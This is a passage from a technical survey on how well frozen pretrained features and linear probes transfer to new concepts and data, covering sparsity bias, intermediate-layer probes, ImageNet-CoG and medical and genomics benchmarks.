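Each entry in the bottom row is the weighted sum of its column. For (−1, 0), the sum is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.175.

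The four points form a diamond with the positives at opposite corners, so no straight line separates positives from negatives. A linear head must misclassify at least one point, and its error is lowest when that is only the point with the least mass, (−1, 0). The rule "positive if the first feature exceeds 0.5" misclassifies only that point, giving an error of 17.5%. This rule doesn't use the second feature, so a network with a sparsity bias keeps only the first.

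The user freezes this network and trains a new linear head for each task. The head can solve tasks 1 and 2 without errors. In task 2, for instance, the positives have a first feature of −1 and the negatives have 0, so a threshold at −0.5 separates them. But in task 3 the positives are at −1 and 1, with the negatives between them at 0. A single threshold cannot separate the negatives from both positives, so the best head misclassifies one of the positive points, which is 25% of the data. The same happens in task 4. A network trained directly on task 3 or task 4 would learn the second feature and make no errors.

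Task 3 fails even though it made up 30% of the pretraining data. If tasks 1 and 2 swapped proportions with tasks 3 and 4, the network would keep the second feature instead and fail on tasks 1 and 2. Which tasks fail therefore depends on these proportions, which the user of a pretrained network did not choose and may not know.

Sparsity bias is an assumption here, but Zhang and Bottou provide some direct evidence for it. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and then used a linear probe to classify the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the network scored 94.9% on its own task and the probe scored 29.2% on the new one. Without it, the network scored 91.4% and the probe 49.7%. Weight decay improved performance on the original task but made the features much less reusable. When they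 trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, leaving out weight decay improved the probe's score by only three points.

### Would a nonlinear head or fine-tuning help?

A nonlinear head could solve all four tasks in the counterexample. The rule "positive if the first feature is not 0" gets every point right. The remaining feature still determines the label, so the representation has lost only information that a linear head can use, not mutual information with the label.

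Yang and colleagues deal with this by assumption. They restrict the analysis to patterns that a linear boundary cannot solve, and argue that such patterns may also occur in the larger set of features on which fine-tuning operates. There, in their view, the user has no way to add a nonlinear step. Their argument relies on fine-tuning changing each weight only slightly. Write w for the pretrained weights and w′ for the fine-tuned ones. Then the output is approximately

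f(x; w′) ≈ f(x; w) + Σ_j (w′_j − w_j) ∂f/∂w_j(x; w)

Each derivative ∂f/∂w_j measures how much the output for input x would change if weight j changed slightly. The derivatives depend only on the input and the pretrained weights, so they are fixed before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning sets only the multipliers w′_j − w_j, so it behaves like a linear probe whose features are these derivatives, known as neural tangent kernel features.

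This reply is only partly convincing. ResNet-18 has more than 11 million weights and a derivative for each, but only 512 ordinary features. Two photographs with the same 512 features can still differ in their derivatives for earlier layers, so fine-tuning can separate images that no head could. The approximation also fails once the weights move far from their pretrained values.

Whether fine-tuning can recover a dropped feature depends on how pretraining dropped it. Suppose the second feature, x₂, passes through two weights in a row and contributes a × b × x₂ to the output. If pretraining has reduced only a to zero, the output's derivative with respect to a is b × x₂, so fine-tuning can recover the feature. If both weights are zero, both derivatives are zero for every input, so gradient-based training cannot recover it. Weight decay pushes both weights towards zero. The counterexample shows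 that permanent loss is possible, but not how often it happens in real networks. Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features.

### Misleading features and retrained heads

Yang and colleagues draw their evidence from real networks mostly by reinterpreting earlier experiments, including a genomics comparison in which small networks trained directly on each task beat large pretrained ones on average. Another set of these experiments, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), involves networks that rely on a misleading clue.

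Kirichenko and her co-authors made each image by stacking two small pictures. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a coat or a dress, or in another version a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the label, but the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, so a network could do well by using the digit alone. After training a network on these images, they replaced its head with a new linear one trained on a balanced set, in which the digit did not predict the label. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of top and bottom.

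Yang and colleagues report that the new head reached 94% on clothing, compared with 97% for a network trained directly, and 81% on vehicles, compared with 90%. They conclude that the digit had kept the network from learning some of the features it needed, and that a new head could not recover them.

The comparison does not fully support that reading. The 97% and 90% come from networks trained and tested on images with the digit blacked out, which is an easier problem than ignoring a visible digit. As a control, Kirichenko et al. also trained a network on the digits alone and then fitted a new head to the stacked images. Even without pretraining on clothing, this network reached 92.1% on clothing, so the 94% is weak evidence of what the main network learned about clothing during pretraining. On vehicles the same control reached only 61.4%, so the main network had learned a good deal about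 cars and trucks, though perhaps not everything.

Kirichenko and colleagues themselves draw nearly the opposite conclusion from these experiments. They argue that networks usually learn the relevant features but that the head weights them badly. Their best evidence comes from an experiment on bird photographs, in which 95% of the training birds appear against a matching background of land or water. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. However, this network started from ImageNet weights, so it may have had good bird features before it was trained on the misleading backgrounds.

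The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the new head did about as well on vehicles as the control that had learned only digits. Sparsity bias predicts this, because a feature for vehicles could not have reduced the error further. When even 1% of the images broke the pattern, the network learned much more about the vehicles.

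Another of Kirichenko's experiments shows the limits of retraining only the last layer. On images whose shape suggests one object and whose texture suggests another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

### Joining the features of several networks

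If each training run keeps only some of the useful features, different runs may keep different ones. Zhang and Bottou tested this by training four copies of ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, which affects such things as the starting weights and the order of the images. They then joined the four lists of features into one and trained a linear probe on it.

| Features | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 (species) | CIFAR-100 |
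|---|---|---|---|
| One wide network of about the same total size | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four networks joined first and trained as one | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four networks trained separately, then joined | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |

The separately trained networks beat the wide one by 9.2 percentage points on species, but by only 0.6 on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues cite the species result as a 9% gain and as evidence that a single run leaves useful features out. The middle row suggests that separate training accounts for only about half of that gain, because the same four-part network still beat the wide one by 4.6 points when trained in a single run. That row still supports sparsity bias, because Zhang and Bottou found that one part contributed nearly everything in four-part networks trained in a single run.

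Joining the features of several networks does not have to take more pretraining compute. Yang and her co-authors trained four copies of a network for 100,000 steps each and compared them with one copy trained for 450,000. The joined features scored 42.9% on species and the single network 33.7%, although the two scored almost the same on ImageNet. Using the joined features does take more compute and storage, since every image has to go through four networks and has four times as many features.

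The gain also depends on how the user adapts the joined networks. Fine-tuning them together as one large network gave very poor results in Zhang and Bottou's experiments. It worked much better to fine-tune each one separately, freeze them all and then train a head on the joined features.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to look for the missing features elsewhere in the same network. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained linear probes at many points inside vision transformers, a newer type of image network. When the new data differed from the pretraining data, probes on intermediate layers did better than those on the last layers.

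### How many features to keep

Adding features also gives the head more weights to learn. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analysed this trade-off in a simplified, exactly solvable model. Pretraining in the model is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which unlabelled data vary most. The representation keeps the top m directions, and the head is a linear regression fitted to n labelled examples.

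The model makes strong assumptions. The data are Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction except one, where the variance is larger. That direction may differ between the pretraining data and the labelled data. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The results are exact only in the limit where the numbers of dimensions and examples all grow large together.

Keeping too few directions discards part of the signal. Keeping too many lets the head fit noise. As long as m is smaller than n, the model multiplies the noise in the labels, together with any signal the features miss, by

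m / (n − m)

With 500 labelled examples, this factor is 0.11 for 50 directions and 9 for 450. It becomes very large as the number of directions approaches the number of examples, then falls again once there are more directions than examples. Fitting a plain linear regression to 512 features with about 500 labels is therefore close to the worst case. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, which the basic model does not do.

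When the target lies along the special direction, the best representation size depends on how much unlabelled and labelled data there is. If both are scarce, PCA cannot reliably find the right direction, and it is best to keep nearly all directions. If unlabelled data are plentiful but labels are few, a small representation is best. If labels are plentiful, the head can be trained to weight the directions correctly, and compression helps little.

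Njaradi's team found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of small language models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. With 2,000 labelled examples, models that had pretrained for longer benefited from stronger compression, but with only about 100, the best representation was large again. They attribute this to weak alignment, meaning that sentiment did not lie along the directions in which the features varied most.

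Weak alignment is the main danger for an analyst studying an unusual concept. In the family album described earlier, PCA would rank the indoor or outdoor setting above the smiles, so a strongly compressed representation could lose the smiles altogether. PCA never uses the analyst's labels, so it would choose the same directions whether she was studying smiles or settings.

The result is consistent with the gains from joining networks. Njaradi and her co-authors vary how many directions to keep from a single round of pretraining, whereas Zhang and Bottou add features that proved useful in other training runs. The added features helped even when the head was trained on only one or five labelled examples per class. A user with few labels could therefore reasonably start with a broad set of features and compress it, provided she checks on held-out labels that the compressed features still capture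 her concept.

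## Controlled experiments on the distance between training data and new data

The theory shows that frozen features can lose a concept, but not how different the new data must be before this happens in a real network. To find out, some researchers choose new data at a known distance from the pretraining data, keep other conditions the same, and measure how well a linear probe on the frozen features still works.

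### Concepts further and further from ImageNet

*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-CoG, a benchmark that tests how well networks pretrained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories handle categories outside that set. All the photographs come from the full ImageNet database, so their source and labelling method stay the same while the concepts change.

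The full database has 21,841 categories. The researchers removed the original 1,000 and any category that contains one of them, such as "cat", which contains "tiger cat". They also removed all categories of people, categories with fewer than 782 photographs and a few others, which left 5,146.

To measure how far each of these is from the original categories, they used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The similarity of two concepts a and b is

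sim(a, b) = 2 IC(c) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

where c is the narrowest category that contains both. IC, the information content of a category, is −log p, where p is the share of all concepts that belong to it, so narrow categories have a high IC. Suppose the hierarchy has 1,000 concepts. Two breeds of cat count as one concept each, so each has an IC of log 1,000, or 6.9. If "cat" covers 10 concepts, its IC is 4.6 and the two breeds have a similarity of 0.67. A breed of cat and a kind of beetle may have only "animal" in common. If that covers 400 concepts, its IC is 0.9 and their similarity is 0.13.

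Sariyildiz and his co-authors ranked the new categories by how similar each one is to its closest match among the original 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then divided the ranking into five levels of 1,000 categories, from the closest (level 1) to the furthest (level 5). Each level has about 1.1 million training photographs, nearly as many as the original set, so the accuracies are comparable.

They then froze 31 published networks and trained linear probes on the original categories and on each level. The table gives the results for five of them, where random guessing would score 0.1%. CutMix is a training method that pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes their labels, while DINO trains without labels. The two DeiT networks are vision transformers, and DeiT-B has more than three times as many weights as any of the others.

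| Network | Original categories | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 67.9% | 63.1% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.3% | 64.8% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 52.9% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50 with DINO | 74.8% | 71.1% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 51.5% |
| DeiT-B, distilled | 84.2% | 73.7% | 68.1% | 64.4% | 63.4% | 57.5% |

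Accuracy fell gradually with distance. The plain ResNet-50 lost 24 points between the original categories and level 5, but still got more than half of the level 5 photographs right. Its features therefore contain a lot of information about categories it never trained on.

The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 separately on each level to test whether the distant categories were simply harder for any network. The linear probes fell further behind the fine-tuned networks as distance increased, so at least part of the probes' loss in accuracy comes from the frozen features. The size of the loss also depends on how distance is measured. When the researchers re-ranked the categories by the similarity of their written descriptions, the furthest levels were noticeably easier.

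Distant concepts also needed more labels. With eight labelled photographs per category, the ResNet-50 probe reached 90% of its final accuracy on the original categories, but only 56% of its final accuracy on level 5. Accuracy on the distant categories rose with more labels, so the features did contain information about them, but in a form that was harder to learn from.

### ImageNet accuracy as a guide to good features

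CutMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the original ImageNet categories by 2.5 points but lowered it by 6.2 points on the distant concepts in level 5. DINO lost one point on the original categories and gained 5.6 on level 5. Choosing between these networks by their ImageNet scores would therefore have meant picking the less accurate one for distant concepts.

This seems to contradict a well-known earlier result. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 image networks on 12 other datasets, including food, flowers, textures and aircraft. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning.

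However, Kornblith and his co-authors had retrained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used publicly available versions, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training choices, including label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the right answer, and dropout, which switches off random features during training. The four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they changed average accuracy with frozen features by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. They mattered much less after fine-tuning.

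ImageNet accuracy predicts the quality of frozen features only among networks trained in the same way. Zhang and Bottou's results with weight decay also suggest this.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since even the newest networks in ImageNet-CoG date from 2021. Repeating the benchmark with current networks is difficult because many are trained on huge collections of web images, and nobody can be sure which concepts those collections leave out. Sariyildiz and colleagues already had this problem with CLIP, which was trained on about 400 times as many images as ImageNet contains, all taken from the web with captions. Concepts far from ImageNet are not necessarily far from CLIP's training data, and CLIP scored slightly higher on level 4 (64.0%) than on level 3 (63.5%).

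### Images of pure noise

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing images unlike anything in the pretraining data. Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025) did this in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* to test methods for learning a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Many of these methods rely on frozen features, which assumes the same features will suit every future task.

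They generated 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in which every value was random noise. To assign the classes, they drew one random pattern v of the same size, repeated it for red, green and blue, and calculated

s = Σ_i v_i x_i

where x_i is the i-th of an image's 3,072 values. Images with a positive s formed one class and those with a negative s the other. The boundary, where s is zero, is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A linear head on the raw pixels could in principle get every image right, because a weighted sum of pixels defines the classes.

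The researchers enlarged the images to 224 pixels, passed them through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a one-layer and a two-layer head on 40,000 of them. Neither head could do the task. Accuracy with the two-layer head stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, even on the training images. A convolutional network trained directly on the pixels reached 80.6%.

On ordinary photographs, the same kind of features worked well with an even simpler method. Bayle and colleagues averaged the ResNet-18 features of each class and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. This method classified 77.2% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 53.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

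ResNet-18's failure is more likely to come from its filters having adapted to photographs than from its final averaging over positions. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in photographs but are unrelated in noise. Averaging could matter because the label depends on where each bright or dark pixel lies, but it cannot be the only cause, since the network that succeeded also averages over positions at the end. That network also had a different design, so training a ResNet-18 from scratch on the noise images would have been a closer comparison.

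Bayle and colleagues conclude that the network loses a significant part of the information about the classes when it extracts features. Their results directly support a weaker claim, that neither head could learn to use whatever information remained. They also changed two things at once, because both the images and the labelling rule were unlike anything in ImageNet. Applying the same random rule to ordinary photographs would help to show which change matters more.

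### Where in the network a concept is lost

A concept missing from the last layer's features may still be present in an earlier layer. To check, researchers train a separate linear probe on each layer's output.

Suppose a probe on layer 9 can predict which way a bird is facing, but a probe on layer 16 cannot. Layer 16 receives the image only through earlier layers, so by the data processing inequality it cannot hold more information about direction than layer 9. The first nine layers must have preserved this information, and the later ones either removed it or rearranged it so that a linear head can no longer use it. An ornithologist could then take her features from layer 9 without retraining the network.

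A linear probe's success on a middle layer does not show that pretraining taught the network the concept. In the noise experiment, a linear probe could have separated the classes using only the raw pixels.

*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied how often later layers make features less useful for other datasets. It tested the tunnel effect, a 2023 hypothesis about networks with more weights than their task requires. According to this hypothesis, the early layers build features that a linear head can use, and the remaining layers form a "tunnel" that compresses those features. With each layer of the tunnel, probes for the network's own task would improve or stay level, while probes for other datasets would get worse.

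The original evidence came from small images with few categories. Harun and his co-authors trained 64 networks on up to 100 categories, varying the size of the images, the number of categories, the design of the network and other factors. They then trained probes layer by layer, both for each network's own task and for eight other datasets, such as flowers, birds and pets. This took 8,604 probes. For each of the other datasets, they calculated the percentage of the best layer's accuracy that remained near the end of the network:

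r = 100 × a_last / a_best

Here a_last is the accuracy of a probe on the features just before the network's original head. If the best layer gives 60% accuracy and these features give 45%, r is 75%.

Averaged over the eight datasets, r was below 80% in 39 of the 64 networks, which the researchers call a strong tunnel. Another 13 had a medium tunnel and eight a weak one. The remaining four had an r of at least 95%, which counts as no tunnel.

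The training data explained much of the difference. Increasing the number of categories raised r the most. Training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the photographs raised the average r from 64% to 78%. Larger images also helped. In one 17-layer network, probes for other datasets began to get worse at layer 9 after training on 32-pixel images and at layer 13 after training on 224-pixel images. The number of weights per training image, which the 2023 study had considered the main cause, had only a minor effect.

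In the network trained on 32-pixel images, the probe for its own task reached 95% of its final accuracy only at layer 14, five layers after the other probes had begun to decline. A user therefore can't use performance on the original task to find the best layer for a new concept.

Harun and colleagues also tested widely used networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. These did much better than most of these 64 networks, and only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. But the test datasets consisted mostly of everyday subjects, so results may differ on other data, as they did for the vision transformers in *Layer by layer, module by module*.

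### Middle layers when the categories stay the same

Harun and colleagues tested their probes on new categories, whereas Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, kept the categories and changed the data, as happens when a hospital uses a classifier trained at another. They froze published networks already trained on the task and trained a linear probe on each layer.

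In one set of experiments, the probes learned from many labelled examples of the changed data. The table shows how many percentage points were gained by using the best earlier layer instead of the usual approach of retraining only the last layer. In the first row, the network was trained on handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the digit, and the relation between colour and digit then changed. For the faces, the figure is for accuracy on the worst-performing group of people.

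| Changed data | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 with added noise | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Celebrity faces | +6.3 | – |

The gain of 16.8 points on the digits is hard to dismiss, and it means that the ResNet's earlier layers still contained information about the digits' shapes that a new head on the last layer could not recover. The transformers gained almost nothing, and differences of about one point may come partly from picking the best of several layers. Uselis and Oh used published networks, so the ResNets and transformers may also have been trained differently, and the results do not prove that transformers avoid this problem.

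An earlier layer can have an unfair advantage if it outputs more numbers, because its probe then has more weights. Uselis and Oh controlled for this and got similar results. They also got similar results with nonlinear probes. If the later layers had only rearranged the information, a nonlinear probe on the last layer should have recovered more of it. This makes it more likely that the later layers lost information, although a still more flexible probe might have recovered more.

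In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained the probes only on the original data and tested them on the changed data. Using an earlier layer improved accuracy by 7% on the coloured digits and 20% on a dataset of celebrity faces. Unlike the first set, these experiments show that a rule learned from the earlier layer was more likely to remain valid when the data changed. The researchers still used labelled examples of the changed data to choose the layer, so a user without such examples would have to guess which layer to use.

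### Too little variety in pretraining

In both studies of middle layers, a network first builds useful features and then damages them. Features can also be poor because the pretraining data did too little to train the network to distinguish one thing from another. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) investigated this in *Facts in Stats*, using small language models and artificial text.

Each sequence has 50 tokens and combines a fact with a template. A fact is a pair of tokens that belong together, like a country and its capital. A template sets the positions of the two tokens and the statistical pattern of the filler tokens around them. The 100 facts and 10 templates allow 1,000 combinations. Each fact appeared in only one template in the least varied training data, giving 100 combinations, and in nine templates in the most varied, giving 900. Individual facts and templates were about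 equally common in both cases.

The models then had to complete a sequence given its first half. Models trained on the least varied data were nearly perfect on combinations they had seen, but on new combinations they often produced the wrong fact, put it in the wrong place or got the filler wrong, depending on how the templates differed. When the facts stood in the same position in every template, low variety only made the models learn the facts later.

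Behnia and her co-authors tested whether a new output layer, which turns the last features into a score for each possible next token, could repair such a model. They froze everything else and retrained that layer from scratch on the most varied data. Performance on new combinations barely improved, even though the new layer had 900 combinations to learn from.

In the reverse experiment, an output layer trained only on the least varied data handled new combinations perfectly when its frozen features came from a model trained on the most varied data. Performance dropped when those features continued training on the less varied data.

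This contrasts with the bird photographs of Kirichenko and colleagues, where retraining the last layer solved most of the problem. A few of those photographs broke the pattern, whereas in the least varied text a fact never appeared outside its one template, so nothing in the training data required the model to separate the fact from the template. The stacked images in which the digit always matched the label are a closer comparison, and a new head recovered little there too.

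Taking features from a middle layer might not have helped here. Behnia and colleagues replaced parts of a model with those of one trained on varied text, then trained the rest on the least varied data. Replacing only the token embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with, corrected the position of the facts and the pattern of the filler, which suggests that some of the damage begins at the first step. Producing the right facts required a good output layer and either good embeddings or good attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on the others).

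After about 3,000 training steps, models trained with an intermediate amount of variety recalled facts best in new templates. By 16,000 steps, models trained on the most varied data had caught up, while those trained on the least varied data still failed in two of the three kinds of template design. These models had only four layers and 32 numbers per token, and the filler used just three different tokens. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how much variety a real language model needs.

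### From a chosen distance to an analyst's own data

ImageNet-CoG changes the categories but keeps the source of the photographs the same, which makes its results easier to interpret. Real collections usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. Tissue slides, for example, differ from ImageNet in their categories, colours, magnification and equipment, and the effects of these differences may compound. The ResNet-50 probe's loss of 17 points at level 3 therefore cannot be used to predict its loss on tissue slides.

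Many concepts also have no obvious distance from the pretraining data. WordNet has a category for "deer", but an analyst may care about antlers, open mouths or the direction a bird is facing, which do not correspond to its categories. Even a familiar subject can require unfamiliar distinctions. Kornblith and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 196 types of car, and it scored 93.3% when it started from ImageNet weights and 92.7% when it started from random ones. On 100 types of aircraft, the scores were 89.0% and 88.8%. Pretraining hardly helped, even though ImageNet contains both cars and aircraft. All the weights continued to train in these experiments, so the results do not measure frozen features directly, but they show that pretraining is not always useful for a familiar subject.

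Finally, benchmark scores are averages over many categories, but an analyst usually has one concept in mind. A score of 52% over 1,000 categories can include some that the probe nearly always gets right and others that it nearly always misses. The analyst also has far fewer labels than ImageNet-CoG, which has at least 732 training photographs per category. With the same features but only one labelled photograph per category, the ResNet-50 probe's score on level 5 fell from 52.0% to 12.2%.

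## Benchmark comparisons in medicine, genomics and satellite imaging

Benchmarks built from real scans, genomes and satellite images show how pretrained features perform on data that people want to analyse, but they cannot isolate causes as a controlled experiment can. Conclusions also depend heavily on the baseline, because a frozen network can compare well with other pretrained networks but poorly with a small network trained directly on the task.

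### A photograph network on medical scans

DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers trained without labels on 1.7 billion ordinary pictures from Instagram, so X-rays and tissue slides differ greatly from its training data. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze three of the smaller models and tested them on medical images.

DINOv3 takes colour images as input, so the researchers copied each grey image into the red, green and blue channels. For chest X-rays, they trained a linear probe on the features. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, or slices, but DINOv3 accepts only flat images, so they passed each slice through the network separately and averaged the features over the whole scan before training the probe.

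The classifiers were scored by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with a condition than to a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with an AUC of 0.787 ranks about 79 of 100 such pairs correctly.

Other tasks required outlining something in a scan and used different measures. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. Variation of information adds up the errors from splitting one neuron into several and merging several into one, so lower is better. The table compares the best DINOv3 version on each task with the best competitor.

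| Task | Measure | DINOv3 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 conditions | AUC | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUC | 0.871 | 0.883 (BiomedCLIP) |
| CT scans, 18 abnormalities | AUC | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Lymph-node slides, cancer | AUC | 0.840 | 0.965 (UNI) |
| Neurons of a fruit fly, electron microscopy | Variation of information | 1.78 | 0.57 |
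| Tumours, whole-body PET and CT | Dice | 14.5% | 62.5% |
| Tumours, head-and-neck PET and CT | Dice | 40.1% | 55.9% |

BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million medical images and their accompanying text from research articles. DINOv3, which had no medical training, scored 0.009 higher than BiomedCLIP on one set of X-rays and 0.012 lower on the other, so the two performed about equally. That is impressive for DINOv3, though BiomedCLIP was built for medical images in general rather than X-rays specifically.

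DINOv3's lead on CT scans is larger but less reliable. As Liu and colleagues point out, CT-CLIP had only about 50,000 scans to learn from. The lead also nearly vanished when they replaced the probe with a simpler method that labels each scan according to the scans with the most similar features, with the same DINOv3 version scoring 0.737. The useful features were present, but giving them enough weight required a probe and a very large labelled collection. An analyst who sorts scans by overall similarity would see much less of the benefit.

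DINOv3 did much worse than two networks pretrained on pathology images at detecting from lymph-node slides whether breast cancer had spread. The dataset had 270 slides for training and 129 for testing. Because a slide is too large to process in one pass, the researchers cut each one into squares of 224 by 224 pixels and computed frozen features for every square. A small trained network then weighted the squares and combined them into one prediction. The pathology networks, UNI and CONCH, scored 0.965 and 0.961. DINOv3 scored 0.840, about the same as an old ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet (0.842).

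The specialists kept their lead on slides from hospitals that had supplied none of the training slides. UNI scored 0.932 there and ResNet-50 0.852. (Pathology features can also carry traces of the hospital a slide came from, which is a separate problem.)

### Shift, slices or a weak head

The slide result is the best evidence that the shift in data itself lowered performance. All the networks received the same image squares and fed the same kind of head, and slides are two-dimensional, so no depth information was lost. Another head might have made better use of DINOv3's features, but it would have had to close a gap of 0.125.

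The PET and microscopy results are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues compared frozen features with purpose-built networks that had all their weights trained on the task. The shift from the pretraining data, the slicing and the lightweight head could each have contributed to the gap in performance.

Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much slicing and a light head lower scores. They used much the same method to outline organs and tumours in ten collections of CT and MRI scans. The best DINOv3 version for each collection scored 3 to 12 points below nnU-Net, a purpose-built network. The gap to the best network on head-and-neck tumours was not much larger, at 16 points, and DINOv3 beat one purpose-built network there, UNETR++, which scored 30.0%. The 48-point gap on whole-body scans needs some further explanation.

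Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 responds to shapes, while PET shows where tissue is consuming sugar. This is plausible, but the head may also have failed. Given CT scans alone, it found essentially no tumours in either collection, and in some runs it labelled everything as background. Tumours fill a tiny part of a whole body, so a poorly trained head can end up doing this. The purpose-built networks all received both kinds of scan, so their scores don't show how much of the tumour was visible in CT or PET alone.

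In electron microscopy, the spatial resolution of DINOv3's features probably mattered as well as their content. The network produces one feature vector for each 16-by-16-pixel square. At 4 nanometres per pixel, each square is 64 nanometres wide, several times the thickness of a cell membrane. Unless the software enlarges the images first, the head has to draw boundaries much finer than this grid, which would be difficult even if the images resembled the training data.

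The researchers describe the error rates as an order of magnitude worse than those of purpose-built networks. This is roughly true of the smallest DINOv3, but the largest was only three to five times worse. On mouse tissue, the error was 9.0 for the smallest version and 2.8 for the largest. Both versions were pretrained on the same kind of data, so the shift to microscopy cannot be the only cause of the high error rates.

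Results can vary by concept even within one collection. On 380 endoscopy frames, the small DINOv3 outlined polyps with a Dice score of 93.9%, compared with 86.3% for EAT, a specialist network. For "suspicious" areas of tissue, it scored 25.3%, compared with 82.6% for EAT. These scores are noisy because there are so few frames, but they fit the explanation about shapes, since a polyp is a distinct lump, while a suspicious area may differ from its surroundings only in colour or texture.

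Similarly, in videos of robotic surgery, the large DINOv3 was the best network tested at separating instruments from everything else, with an overlap score of 92.2%. When it also had to distinguish seven types of instrument, its score fell to 64.0%, while a network built for the task reached 76.2%. Both tests used the same images and the same frozen network, so a measure of how much surgical video differs from the Instagram images used for training could not have predicted the difference.

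### Small networks without pretraining

UNI's success suggests that people with unusual data should look for a network pretrained on the same kind of data. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps, compared with no pretraining, in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. Developers had published many specialist foundation models in these fields but had often compared them only with one another.

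DASHA automates the work of an engineer who designs a network for one task. It starts from a standard convolutional network and chooses, for each layer, how many positions a filter covers and how far apart they are. It then tries 200 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and trains the most promising network using only the labelled data for that task.

Most of the foundation models in this comparison were fine-tuned, which usually gives better results than using frozen features. The study therefore provides a baseline for frozen features to beat but doesn't test them directly.

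DASHA averaged 0.761 on 18 genomics tasks, compared with 0.725 for Caduceus-PH, the best foundation model, and 0.700 for the multispecies Nucleotide Transformer, which has 500 million weights. DASHA's largest network had 10.5 million weights.

DASHA's lead came from ten tasks about histone marks, chemical tags on the proteins that DNA wraps around. It averaged 0.694 on these, compared with 0.573 for the Nucleotide Transformer. On the other eight tasks, the Nucleotide Transformer was slightly ahead, with 0.858 against 0.846. Those tasks mostly involve promoters, where a cell starts reading a gene, and splice sites, where it cuts pieces out of its copy of the gene.

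Datta and colleagues tested frozen features on the same benchmark. The table combines results from both studies for three tasks, where a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Nucleotide Transformer, frozen | Nucleotide Transformer, fine-tuned | DASHA, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters (all types) | 0.928 | 0.976 | 0.958 |
| Splice sites (all types) | 0.687 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| One histone mark, H3K4me3 | 0.204 | 0.410 | 0.714 |

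Frozen features were nearly good enough for promoters, which have a recognisable overall composition. A splice site depends on particular bases at an exact position, and averaging the features along a sequence can weaken that signal. Datta and colleagues tried up to six ways of combining the features for each network. The choice affected the results, but selecting the best one on held-out training data did not close the gap. Fine-tuning closed it, so the DNA sequences contained the necessary information.

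The failure on the histone mark is more serious, because even the fine-tuned network scored far below one trained without any other DNA. Part of this gap could be due to uneven effort, since Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' genomics scores from earlier publications, while DASHA searched for a good design and settings for every task.

In satellite imaging, specialist pretraining helped a little. The best specialist network, DOFA-Large, was pretrained on 8 million satellite images and averaged 78.8 over nine tasks, about two points more than a general network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (76.7). DASHA averaged 77.9, and a plain ResNet-50 trained from scratch averaged 73.8.

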